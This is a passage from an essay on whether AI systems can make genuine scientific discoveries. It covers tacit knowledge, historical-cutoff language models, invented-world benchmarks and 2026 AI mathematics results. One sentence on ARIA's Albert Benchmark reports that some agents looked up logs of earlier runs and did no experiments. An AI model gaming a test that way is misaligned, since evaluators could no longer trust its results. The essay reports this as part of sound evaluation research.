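Popper thought a scientific theory must rule something out. Felin and Holweg's claim that language models cannot generate new knowledge beyond "random flukes" does poorly by this standard, because it lets them dismiss any single success as a fluke. Zahavy's proposal does better, because a language model that came up with something like the equivalence principle from text alone would refute it. The mathematical results of 2026 don't refute it, since it concerns the physical sciences.

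Wolf also expected AI to produce a formal proof more elegant than any by the best mathematicians and, to his credit, said in advance that this wouldn't be a paradigm shift. He proposed testing whether a model starts producing the right questions about a recent discovery it wasn't trained on. Researchers have since tried related experiments with general relativity. Shalyt and colleagues also propose putting AI in artificial worlds with hidden laws. If it found simple theories there but none in real physics, that might be because physics has no simple, testable theories left to find.

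Deutsch's position is the hardest to pin down, because he denies that anyone can test for general intelligence as they would test software. However, Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* recounts how Altman asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain how it did so and why it chose the problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence, according to The Decoder.

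Passing the test would clearly refute the claim that language models can't do it, but failing would mean little, since no human has solved quantum gravity either. The story is weak evidence by itself, because a language model can write a plausible account of its motives whether or not it is true. A record of the problems it considered and rejected along the way would be better evidence.

A smaller result would be enough. Suppose an AI system, without anyone telling it where to look, proposed a new principle that fitted the known data no better than the accepted theory, and later measurements favoured the new principle. If this happened several times in different fields, it would be very hard to explain as luck or as fitting existing data.

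## Intelligence as bodily, tacit and social skill

New measurements can decide between two theories only if somebody can get the apparatus to work. In 1970 Harry Collins, then a sociology student at the University of Essex, began studying physicists who were trying to copy a new type of laser, according to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). He described the case in *The TEA Set* (1974), and *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) returns to it. Physicists who worked from the circuit diagram naturally put a capacitor the size of a car battery on the bench, and their lasers didn't work. Those who had spent time with a successful group tended to copy its layout and mount the capacitor upside down, just above the electrode. This kept the connecting lead short and its inductance (resistance to sudden changes in current) low. A group could get this right even if nobody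 in it knew that inductance mattered.

Some philosophers and sociologists conclude from such cases that people acquire expert intelligence by taking part in a practice, and that nobody can acquire it from the texts the practice produces. If they are right, a model that had read everything about lasers would be in the same position as the physicists with the diagram.

### Polanyi on tacit knowledge

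Tacit knowledge is Michael Polanyi's term for knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words. Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, begins his argument in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) with cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to explain how. He distinguishes what we attend to from what we rely on. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on the feel of the bat, and if he looks at the bat he misses. The details we rely on help only while they stay in the background, so we usually can't list them. An observer might identify some of them later, but a learner given the list would still have to discover alone how to combine them.

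Polanyi noted that students learn many skills of this kind in university laboratories and hospitals, including how to identify specimens by their appearance. A textbook lists the symptoms of a disease, but the list is useless until the student has practised at the bedside. Learning to classify new insect specimens takes years. He also cited experiments in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. People came to expect the shock after those syllables, but when asked what made them expect it, they named the wrong ones. He suspected that scientists' hunches often work this way.

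Polanyi's argument is convincing about instructions, but machines can now do some of the tasks he used as examples. Boon (2019), in *How scientists are brought back into science*, lists classifying cancers and biological species among the tasks that machine learning now does. A program can learn to tell black spruce from white spruce using labelled pictures, without the list of rules that Polanyi rightly thought would not be enough. Boon still expects people to be needed to ask relevant questions and work out what kind of problem they face.

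### Dreyfus on skilled coping

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticized AI from the 1960s onwards, used a similar argument against programs built from experts' rules. In the account he developed with his brother Stuart, beginners follow rules that they can apply without understanding the situation. With experience, they start to recognize whole situations and notice what matters in them. Experts mostly see what a situation calls for and do it, which Dreyfus called skilled coping. Experts who are asked for their rules fall back on the ones they learned as beginners, and a program that follows those rules will not perform like an expert. Adding more rules doesn't solve the problem, because every rule has exceptions and the program then needs further rules to decide which facts are relevant. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies and needs, so some things already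 matter to them.

Suppose a new student follows the protocol and feeds a culture of human cells every second day. An experienced technician looks at the cells under the microscope, decides they are in poor condition and feeds them early. If the student asks why, the technician might mention the cells' shape, but healthy cells sometimes have that shape too, and the technician didn't use a checklist.

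DENDRAL is a partial counterexample, since chemists stated enough rules for the program to do expert work. But it worked in one narrow field, and Dreyfus's objection explains fairly well why programs of that kind didn't spread to most other fields. The objection applies less directly to a language model, which learns from examples and practice.

### Why the frontier depends on talk

For Collins, skill belongs to groups as much as to individuals. One of his cases is sapphire, which physicists were considering for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. They measure its quality by setting a crystal vibrating and timing how long the vibration lasts. A Moscow group reported times that no Western laboratory could reproduce for about twenty years, and Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes this partly to tacit knowledge. The Russians hung the crystal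 from a Chinese silk thread greased with pig fat, and the exact technique was too subtle to describe. A Glasgow group succeeded only after the two teams visited each other. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), an editorial on the dispute, calls the significance of tacit knowledge "moot". The two sides also distrusted each other, which can slow a replication just as much.

According to Collins and Thorne, new scientific ideas first circulate in conversation within small groups of experts who trust one another. Most are useless, and criticism removes many before anyone writes much about them. The rest pass into emails, preprints and journals, and experts gradually come to agree. Language models learn from the written part of this process, so they should be reliable about settled science. When Collins and Thorne asked several models whether vaccines cause autism, all of them correctly answered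 no. But the models have no access to the early conversations, in which scientists learn what to take seriously.

To show what the models miss, Collins and Thorne describe how Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a physics professor's paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. One respondent called it professionally done, but they all decided not to follow it up. Their reasons were that they had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had achieved little, the same few people kept citing one another, and the style and the hostility to relativity were typical of cranks.

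Collins and Thorne regard nearly all these judgements as tacit. That seems too strong, because a program could look up the journal, the author's record and the citations in a minute. They reply that statistical measures would also exclude every radical newcomer, whereas physicists know when to make an exception. For example, physicists listened to Joe Weber's surprising claim about the sensitivity of his detectors because he had earned their respect. But a newcomer hasn't earned anyone's respect, so the physicists' own method has much the same drawback, and one of them admitted that they might miss "an unknown Einstein".

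### The Monty Hall problem after the apocalypse

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers to let the contestant switch. Switching wins the car two times out of three. In 2023 Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still recommended switching, even though the contestant could see the car. Later versions got this right. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online or developers had corrected the answer by hand.

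To test this explanation, they needed a twist nobody had written about. In late April 2025 they asked 20 systems what a contestant should do if "the few survivors" of an apocalypse played the game.

| Company | Systems |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT 4o, 4o mini, 4 Legacy, o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and Deep Research |
| xAI | Grok 3 and Grok 3 DeepSearch |
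| DeepSeek | DeepSeek and DeepSeek R1 |
| Others | Claude, Meta, Mistral, Cohere, Copilot and Perplexity |

All 20 recommended switching. A few mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. In that case the contestant should keep the first box, which contains a goat two times out of three.

Collins and Thorne asked people the same question after explaining the original puzzle and its solution. They rejected four of the 14 replies, two for giving no reasons and two for disputing the standard solution. The other ten all raised the possibility that a goat would be worth more. One respondent wanted to switch to the box the host had already opened, which is the best choice if the rules allow it, since that box certainly contains a goat.

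They conclude that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people write more down, and that the intelligence "is in the humans". They accept that better design and training also improve models, but think new questions will keep exposing the same weakness.

The comparison wasn't quite fair. The people had just heard the ordinary solution, so they had good reason to suspect a catch in the new version. The models received the question without that preparation, and recommending a switch is correct if the aim is still to win the car. One of the rejected replies was just "yes", which is the answer the models gave. Six of the 20 systems were versions of ChatGPT, so the panel was less varied than its size suggests.

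Another of their results fits their explanation less well. Collins tried a version in which the doors were opaque but the goats had defecated on their way into the boxes. Few people had probably discussed that version online, yet ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne say that how it did so "remains a puzzle". GPT-6 Astra's success on unfamiliar games without instructions also counts against their claim that language models fail whenever a question hasn't been discussed in writing.

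Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the apocalypse test on newer models, and every system originally tested is now old. A repeat would show little, because Collins and Thorne predicted that models would learn the answer once people discussed their paper. A better test would use a new twist each time and keep it private until every model and person had answered.

### Whether the missing knowledge can be recorded

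Some tacit knowledge is tacit only because nobody has written it down. Physicists eventually described the laser's layout in terms of inductance, so anyone could then read about it. Georgescu and Narayanamurti, in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, note that papers leave out most failures and dead ends, which researchers share over lunch or at conferences, and that some of this knowledge is lost when a technician retires. Laboratories could record much more of it, for example by filming procedures or using AI to compile guides to common mistakes from their notebooks. But many groups have little reason to give away knowledge that puts them ahead of competitors.

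Georgescu and Narayanamurti also propose training one model only on methods that worked and another on methods that failed as well, then giving both the same test. This would be a good way to find out how much the missing record of failures matters.

Collins and Thorne expect recording to help only up to a point, because new research creates new tacit skills as people write down the old ones. If they are right, AI could eventually learn everything that is tacit today and still lag behind human scientists at the frontier of research. The delay would depend on how quickly people recorded their work. A laboratory that filmed every experiment and transcribed every meeting might reduce it from years to days.

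Collins and Thorne think it would be dangerous to let models learn from speech in general, since scientists control who takes part in their discussions, whereas a model that listened to everyone would absorb a lot of nonsense. This is a good reason to choose a model's conversations carefully, but it doesn't show that a model couldn't learn from the right ones.

### Hunches that a model cannot pass on

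Language models already have something like tacit knowledge. In *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes giving ChatGPT part of an essay he had never published. After nine paragraphs it named him as the author, but it couldn't point to any specific feature that gave him away. Polanyi similarly observed that people can recognize a face without being able to say how.

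Lee thinks the important difference is when the learning happens. A scientist forms new hunches throughout an experiment, whereas a language model forms nearly all of its hunches in training. A long-running agent keeps notes for its later sessions, but the notes can only contain what it can put into words. Lee compares this to hiring a new temp every week, who starts by reading the previous temp's notes. That would work for a receptionist's job but not for one that takes months of getting to understand a problem.

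The obvious reply is that training by reward lets a model practise. A reader commenting on Georgescu and Narayanamurti's essay on the Cosmos Institute site points out that, in mathematics and programming, nobody then has to write the skill down first. Another reader, commenting on Understanding AI, where Lee's article appeared, accepts that models learn by practice but adds that this won't help with a user's own task unless the task becomes part of the next model's training. That is a serious limitation for a laboratory with an unusual instrument, though it would matter much less if companies could retrain a model cheaply on each week's work.

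### Adam and the robot laboratories

A model can practise on physical things only if it can act on them. King's robot scientist Adam could act on them in one kind of experiment. Biologists knew that yeast contained certain enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions, but not which genes encoded them. Adam had a logical model of yeast's chemistry that included these gaps. It looked for genes that encode the same enzymes in other organisms, searched the yeast genome for similar sequences, and proposed which yeast genes encoded the enzymes.

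Adam then predicted that, if a hypothesis was true, a yeast strain without the gene would grow differently from normal yeast when given certain nutrients. The system chose the strains and nutrients, its robots grew the cultures and measured them repeatedly, and its software compared the growth curves. In 2009 King's group reported that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. The results supported 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence, and the group confirmed some of Adam's conclusions by hand.

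Adam did this without any feel for yeast, because its designers had chosen experiments that robots could do by repeating fixed movements. Collins and Thorne distinguish actions like a salute, which anyone can reproduce by copying the movement, from actions like a greeting, which have to change with the situation. Adam's laboratory work was all of the first kind. Much other work in biology has to be adjusted to the situation, though engineers can often redesign an experiment so that fixed movements are enough.

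King's next robot, Eve, tested possible drugs and used each round of results to choose the next compounds. This method became the model for self-driving laboratories, which choose, run and analyse experiments within limits that people set. Language models later made such laboratories easier to direct. For example, the Coscientist system of 2023 could search equipment manuals, write code and carry out chemistry with automated instruments.

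Automated laboratories can still lack an expert's skill at interpreting experimental results. In 2023 researchers in Berkeley reported that their robotic A-Lab had made dozens of new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and argued that the automated analysis had misidentified many of the products, some of which were already known. The robots had mixed and heated the powders successfully, but the system had trouble identifying the resulting compounds.

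King wrote in August 2026 that machines could automate each component of science and that the remaining problem was to integrate the components. He still rated people higher than machines on flexibility, social intelligence and tacit understanding of experiments. Georgescu and Narayanamurti think robots will have to practise in the laboratory like doctoral students. Engineers could copy what one robot had learned to all the others, which would be a large advantage, but each robot would still have to wait for its experiments to finish.

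### Where AI should lead and where it should trail

If expertise is a skill of this kind, AI should lead where the work is written down and checkable, and trail where one person has to show another how to do it. Progress so far fits this reasonably well. Georgescu and Narayanamurti attribute AI's success in mathematics to the subject's unusually complete written record. But mathematics is also easy to check, and that might be the whole explanation. Researchers could test this by giving an AI system an automated laboratory, a clear measure of success and a technique to learn that nobody has described. If it learned the technique by trial and error, checking would matter more than the written record.

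The bodily and social versions of the view also lead to different predictions about molecular biology. If the obstacle is manual skill, the field should be hard for AI. But Collins and Thorne expect machines to do well there, because molecular biologists agree so closely on methods and assumptions that progress consists mostly of solving set puzzles. They add that any field in which computers contribute new knowledge must be close to this condition. This makes their view hard to test, because they could reclassify a field whenever AI made a discovery in it. To make it testable, they would need to say in advance which fields qualify.

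None of this shows that a machine couldn't acquire the skill. Polanyi's argument is about what people can put into instructions, and a machine can learn without instructions. Dreyfus came closer to arguing that no machine could acquire it. He thought neural networks were more like human skill than rule-based programs were, but doubted that they would generalize as people do without similar bodies and needs. He may be right, but a machine might do excellent chemistry while generalizing differently.

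Collins and Thorne predict that language models will not exceed human understanding, yet they can imagine a model joining a group of physicists and learning from their conversation. They compare such a model to Collins, who spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and came to understand their field. He still couldn't make all of their judgements, which he and Thorne attribute to his lack of general training in physics. They think a machine would need an education structured like a physicist's, and they would like to try giving it one.

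## Tests of discovery with models that lack later knowledge

Whatever intelligence is, it would help to know whether a language model can reach an idea that isn't in its training text. Ordinary tests can't settle this. A current model will give a good argument for why gravity might be the curvature of spacetime, but its training text includes thousands of versions of Einstein's argument. This problem, in which the training data contain answers or hints that the test assumes the model hasn't seen, is called contamination.

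Hints are harder to keep out of these tests than answers. In 2025 a Google system called AI co-scientist proposed how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A group at Imperial College London had reached the same conclusion but had not yet published it. However, the system had been given a 2023 paper by the same group, which provided a large part of the answer by describing how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses in order to spread.

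*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) also notes that telling a current model to behave as if its knowledge stopped earlier doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later events, especially when the later fact bears on the question only indirectly. A model playing a physicist of 1900 might avoid the word "relativity" but still give answers that reflect physicists' later rejection of the ether. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text alone. In a historical-cutoff test, researchers ask such a model to make a discovery from after its cutoff.

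### Two versions of the Einstein Test

In 2026, David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues proposed the fullest version, the Einstein Test. A committee of experts picks a past breakthrough without telling the system's makers which, and assembles everything people knew before it. The system learns only from that collection. The testers give it the problems that scientists of the time could not solve. A team supplies the result of any experiment the system requests, provided the experiment was possible at the time. The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

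Benrimoh and colleagues warn that the testers' guidance must not draw attention to facts whose importance is clear only in hindsight. Their own example shows how difficult this is. For special relativity, they suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had measured time dilation before 1905, and it is a prediction of the theory the system is supposed to find.

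The phrase "formally equivalent" is also a problem. By 1904 Hendrik Lorentz had published the equations that special relativity uses to relate the measurements of observers in relative motion. But he still believed in the ether and, as Djajadikerta recounts, supposed that objects moving through it become shorter. A model could copy Lorentz's equations from its training text and satisfy a committee that checked only the mathematics, so the committee would also have to judge the model's interpretation of them, which is much less clear-cut.

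Demis Hassabis described a simpler version at a conference in New Delhi. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), he would give a machine all human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it discovered general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. He expects a system to pass within a decade.

The 1911 cutoff makes his test easier than it sounds, because the training text would include two of Einstein's key papers on gravity. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. That equivalence is the leap that Zahavy thinks language models can't make. A model that started from it and went on to curved spacetime would have done something extraordinary, but it wouldn't have refuted Zahavy. Training text that ended in 1906 would test his claim much better.

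### A model from before 1900

Michael Hla has come closest to running such a test. He trained Machina Mirabilis, a model with about 3.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on some 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He then told it the results of experiments that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. By his account, it sometimes answered that light is made of definite quantities of energy, and it suggested that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. He saw glimpses of intuition in these answers but thought the model was too small to reason properly.

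The answer about light resembles what Einstein proposed in 1905, but a model could borrow most of it from the many nineteenth-century books that discuss Newton's view that light consists of particles. Einstein added that the energy of each quantum is proportional to the light's frequency, so experimenters knew what to measure. An answer that leaves this out is at most a good guess.

The model also had a good deal of help. Hla chose the experiments, so it didn't have to notice that anything was odd. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), which calls the model GPT-1900, points out a less obvious kind of help. The model learned to follow instructions from answers that a modern language model had written freely. Even if those answers contained no later facts, the model could have learned from them a modern idea of what a good explanation sounds like.

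Luo and colleagues compared Hla's model with Talkie and their own model, TypewriterLM. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. The table also includes the science score of Qwen3-4B, a small modern model. The science questions are multiple-choice and meant for schoolchildren, and guessing would earn roughly 25 percent.

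| Model | Text ends | Harder school science questions | Events before the cutoff recalled | Events after the cutoff recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis | 1900 | 23.9% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 27.9% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 35.6% | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 51.6% | | |

Hla's model did no better than chance on these harder questions and got only 36.7 percent of an easier set right. These scores make it very hard to believe that it reasoned its way to the quantum.

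The comparison is slightly unfair to Machina Mirabilis and TypewriterLM because the questions are in modern English. Luo and colleagues had a modern model rewrite part of another test, about everyday activities, in the English of around 1800. With the rewritten questions, Machina Mirabilis improved from 32 to 36 percent and TypewriterLM from 36 to 40 percent, while Qwen3-4B fell from 66 to 54 percent. Talkie's score barely changed, so the modern wording doesn't seem to explain its weakness.

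### Keeping later knowledge out

To test whether later knowledge had leaked into the models, Luo and colleagues took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and measured the probability each model assigned to a description of each event. Models with early cutoff dates assigned lower probabilities to events from around those dates onwards, whereas a modern model showed no such drop.

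They then asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. The table uses the strict standard, which required a model to give the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. TypewriterLM met this standard for one of the 1,168 events after 1913.

A low leak count on this test doesn't establish that the training set was free of later material. The model with one leak in 1,168 also failed on about 94 percent of the events its training should have covered. If it can't reproduce most of its training data, it will also fail to reproduce most of what leaked. Talkie had no strict leaks, yet Levine and colleagues say that it retains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

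The measure of surprise mostly reflects how much text about a given year a model was trained on, and a few leaked documents would barely affect it. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese whose training text ends in 1840. Its surprise at historical events rises gradually with their date, starting before 1840, because the court chronicles that make up most of its text for that dynasty stop in 1820. Other models of old text show a similar rise whether or not their text ends in 1840.

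Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way periodicals are dated. Library catalogues often date a periodical by the year it began, so later volumes of any series founded before 1913 could get past the filter. Those two facts wouldn't help a model with physics, but the same problem could let in a 1920 article on relativity from a journal founded in 1880, which would be especially damaging to a test of scientific discovery.

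Training a model to converse can also expose it to modern influence. TypewriterLM was trained only on answers composed of words from an old source passage, plus a short list of function words. Talkie's first examples came from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides, but a modern model then judged its replies. After this process, an earlier version of Talkie replied in listicles.

### What a failure shows

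None of these models has discovered relativity, but this is very weak evidence about language models in general because, apart from *Lüshi-1840*, the tests so far have used small models. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) reports on a model with only 110 million parameters, trained only on texts that place the Earth at the centre of the universe. It occasionally produced phrases about a moving Earth but never a coherent argument for one. The paper suggests that a model this small may be unable to keep an explanation consistent over several sentences. Further training on Earth-centred astronomy made such phrases rarer, perhaps because learning the accepted theory more thoroughly made the alternative harder to reach.

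Old text is also scarce and in bad condition. The modern Qwen3-4B learned from about 36 trillion tokens, more than a thousand times as many as Hla's model. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which these models are supposed to lack.

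They also trained a second model on modern web pages, with the same design and the same amount of computing as Talkie. It did better on average, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 cut its lead by about half. Part of Talkie's weakness therefore comes from its training text, not from how language models work.

TypewriterLM's training text covers science worse than most subjects. Nearly 98 percent of it is books from Harvard's library, and only 0.13 percent is the Royal Society's papers. All of it is in English, but Einstein, Planck and Lorentz published much of their most important work in German, so a physicist who had never read a German journal would have been badly placed to discover relativity in 1905.

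How much a shortage of training text excuses a model's failure depends on what one thinks intelligence is. Hla's 22 billion tokens would take a person more than 300 years to read at eight hours a day, and Einstein was 26 when he published special relativity. If intelligence is learning efficiently from little, as Chollet thinks, needing more text than that is itself a failure. Someone who thinks intelligence is mostly accumulated knowledge would reply that Einstein also had teachers, laboratory classes and friends to argue with, none of which the training text includes.

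Larger models will help, but only up to a point, because the supply of historical text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of it, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Current models are far more capable. Training by reward might make up some of the difference, since a model could practise on period mathematics or on simulated pendulums and circuits without reading any later text. The designers would need to ensure that the exercises didn't teach later physics.

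Talkie can't take Hassabis's test, because its text includes fifteen years of writing about general relativity. Easier targets would be more informative. Levine and colleagues suggest inventions and ideas from just after Talkie's cutoff, including a 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They did test whether similar models could write computer programs, which didn't exist in 1930, after seeing a few examples. Larger models did better, but every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best result, a model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. The change is tiny, but it seems to require some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation.

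### What a success would show

If a much better model, with no later knowledge leaked into its training data, came up with relativity after reading a description of the puzzling experiments, whoever wrote the description would still deserve some of the credit. A physicist in 1900 had hundreds of unexplained results to choose from, and most of them turned out to be errors or to have dull explanations. Choosing the few that mattered was a large part of the discovery. Shalyt and colleagues regard posing the right question as the skill that AI in physics most obviously lacks, and here the person who writes the prompt has already done that for the model.

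Still, a model given the puzzling facts has to work out the explanation itself. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. Every leading physicist knew of the result, but according to Djajadikerta, many of them, including Michelson, went on believing in the ether. A model that reached special relativity from that result would have done what Michelson and Lorentz did not, even if someone had told it which result to think about.

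A fairer prompt would also include misleading results. For a test with a 1911 cutoff, these should include Walter Kaufmann's measurements of fast electrons, published in 1906, which seemed to contradict special relativity but later proved unreliable. The prompt should also include reports of N-rays, a nonexistent form of radiation that dozens of French scientists believed they had seen in 1903. A model that favoured relativity over Kaufmann's results and disregarded N-rays would be showing something like scientific judgement.

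Hindsight can also bias the grading. Anyone reading a thousand answers about light will notice the one that mentions quanta and may overlook the rest. Testers should decide in advance how many answers they will read, and report the absurd ones as well as the good ones. Better still, the model could choose its own best answer before any human sees the others.

### Worlds that no book describes

Another way to avoid contamination is to test a program on invented laws. In 2018, according to BBC Science Focus, MIT researchers showed a program a ball bouncing in various simulated worlds, and it worked out the laws of each. The magazine suggests that a program could find E = mc² the same way if objects in its simulated world got heavier as they moved faster. It might, but whoever built that world would already have chosen mass and speed as the quantities to look at.

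Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried this with recent language models. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes the Albert Benchmark, a set of five virtual worlds modelled on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each world has about five rules quite unlike Earth's, and ARIA keeps them secret to keep them out of training data. A team of AI agents gets three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours. One agent makes first observations, another proposes hypotheses and experiments, a third decides which to test, and a fourth runs the experiment. They repeat the cycle until the third agent judges the theory complete.

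OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule in the causal world but only two in the chemistry world. In the other three worlds, neither model found more than three of the five rules. Scores had risen a lot over the previous six months, and stronger models have come out since ARIA published these results in June.

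This is good evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat laws they have read. But ARIA's scoring is generous, because it counts only the best of three attempts in each world and doesn't penalize false rules. A model that submitted five true rules and twenty false ones would get full marks, though in practice other scientists would have to find and discard the false ones. Some agents in early runs also introduced another kind of contamination by looking for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments. ARIA now isolates each run.

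The rules are also new only in content, since a model can probably state even a strange law of chemistry using concepts it already has, such as quantity, temperature and rate, whereas Einstein had to change what "simultaneous" meant. ARIA says it isn't sure whether models can invent new categories and invites suggestions for testing this. A test could use a world whose rules become simple only when stated using a quantity that no instrument measures directly, much as heat makes little sense until one distinguishes it from temperature.

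In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark ideas as puzzles, without their names or the field's technical terms, then ask a model to solve them. This prevents the model from looking up the answer by keyword, but it can still recognize an idea it has read about under another description. A success is therefore ambiguous, while a failure would be revealing, because even a model that had read the solution couldn't use it.

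Thomas Wolf proposes questioning a model about a discovery made after its training ended, which avoids many of these difficulties. The model can be as large as its makers like, and nobody has to transcribe old books. But most recent discoveries have drafts, talks and earlier papers behind them, as the bacterial DNA finding did, and the model may have seen these in training. The test would also need a new discovery for every new model, and discoveries as important as relativity are rare.

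### Whether general intelligence requires Einstein

NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that Elon Musk objected to Hassabis's test because Einstein was so exceptional among humans that it would identify superintelligence, not general intelligence. Musk is right about a model that fails the test, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 had the same knowledge and failed too.

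Hassabis can reply that he uses AGI to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, and Einstein's was a human brain. But by that definition a system would also need the abilities of Mozart and of a good nurse, which a physics test wouldn't detect. El País compares the test to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov and asks where such feats leave everyone who isn't a genius. But Deep Blue could only play chess, and a program that found general relativity might be no better than a student at designing a clinical trial.

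The standard is much more reasonable as a test of whether AI can equal the best scientists, though one discovery is too few. Physicists could assemble fifty discoveries from different fields, ranging from those that several people made independently within a year to those that might have waited decades without a particular person. The historical record would then give a rough human baseline. Several physicists were close to special relativity in 1905, so a model that found it would have matched a small group. Far fewer were close to general relativity in 1911, so a model that also found it, from text ending in 1906, would have very few human equals.

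## AI and the hardest problems in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics avoid much of the trouble with historical tests, because an unsolved problem has no answer to leak. But it can be hard to know whether a problem is still open. In November 2025 OpenAI said that GPT-5 had solved ten of the more than 1,000 problems that Paul Erdős left behind. In fact the model had searched the internet and reproduced existing solutions that hardly anyone had noticed, as *KI-Beweis* (2025) recounts in the German magazine Spektrum.

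Ten days later the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had taken six hours to prove Erdős problem 124, which had been open for more than 30 years. A proof checker confirmed the result, so this one was genuine, but the problem was easier than its age suggested. Erdős had stated it in three papers and left an important condition out of two of them. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, pointed out that the version without the condition follows from a known theorem. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, compared its difficulty to that of a mathematics competition problem.

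### From Erdős to Navier–Stokes

The results of 2026 are much harder to explain away. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI calls this the first "somewhat famous" problem resolved by a language model. In July, Anthropic's Claude resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, and mathematicians had verified the answer by the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026).

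In August OpenAI published ten results from an early version of Astra, including answers to three more Erdős problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding all the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at its public prices. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the model had failed on other major problems, but didn't list them. Gary Marcus, in *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, complained that this gave "a numerator without a denominator". He suspected that the real advance was in finding which problems can be solved by search and checking. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, reproduced about half the results within a day using a Claude model already on sale, which fits that suspicion quite well.

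The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Mathematicians want to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed in the equations can become infinite in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI said that about 10,000 agents had proved that a fluid starting at rest can blow up in this way if an outside force pushes it, and that the proof had a Lean version. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, allows such a force. Three days later the institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports.

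Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related equations with Alpöge, questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on their unpublished drafts. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen them. A system that had seen the drafts would have had less to discover, which is the same problem as contamination in a historical test. In December mathematicians still had less confidence in this proof than in the later one of the Riemann hypothesis, according to a BBC report summarized in Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a blow-up with no outside force, but they had not yet released a data file that others need to check a key step.

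On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, and used an average of three hours' computing per solution. The number of problems tried is roughly the denominator Marcus had asked for. The model claimed success on at most 18 percent of them, or about 9 percent counting the 372 families into which OpenAI sorted the papers. OpenAI has withdrawn three manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs, which leaves 719. Mathematicians still have to check the others in that group by reading them carefully, and they have thousands of pages to get through.

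### What the Riemann hypothesis says

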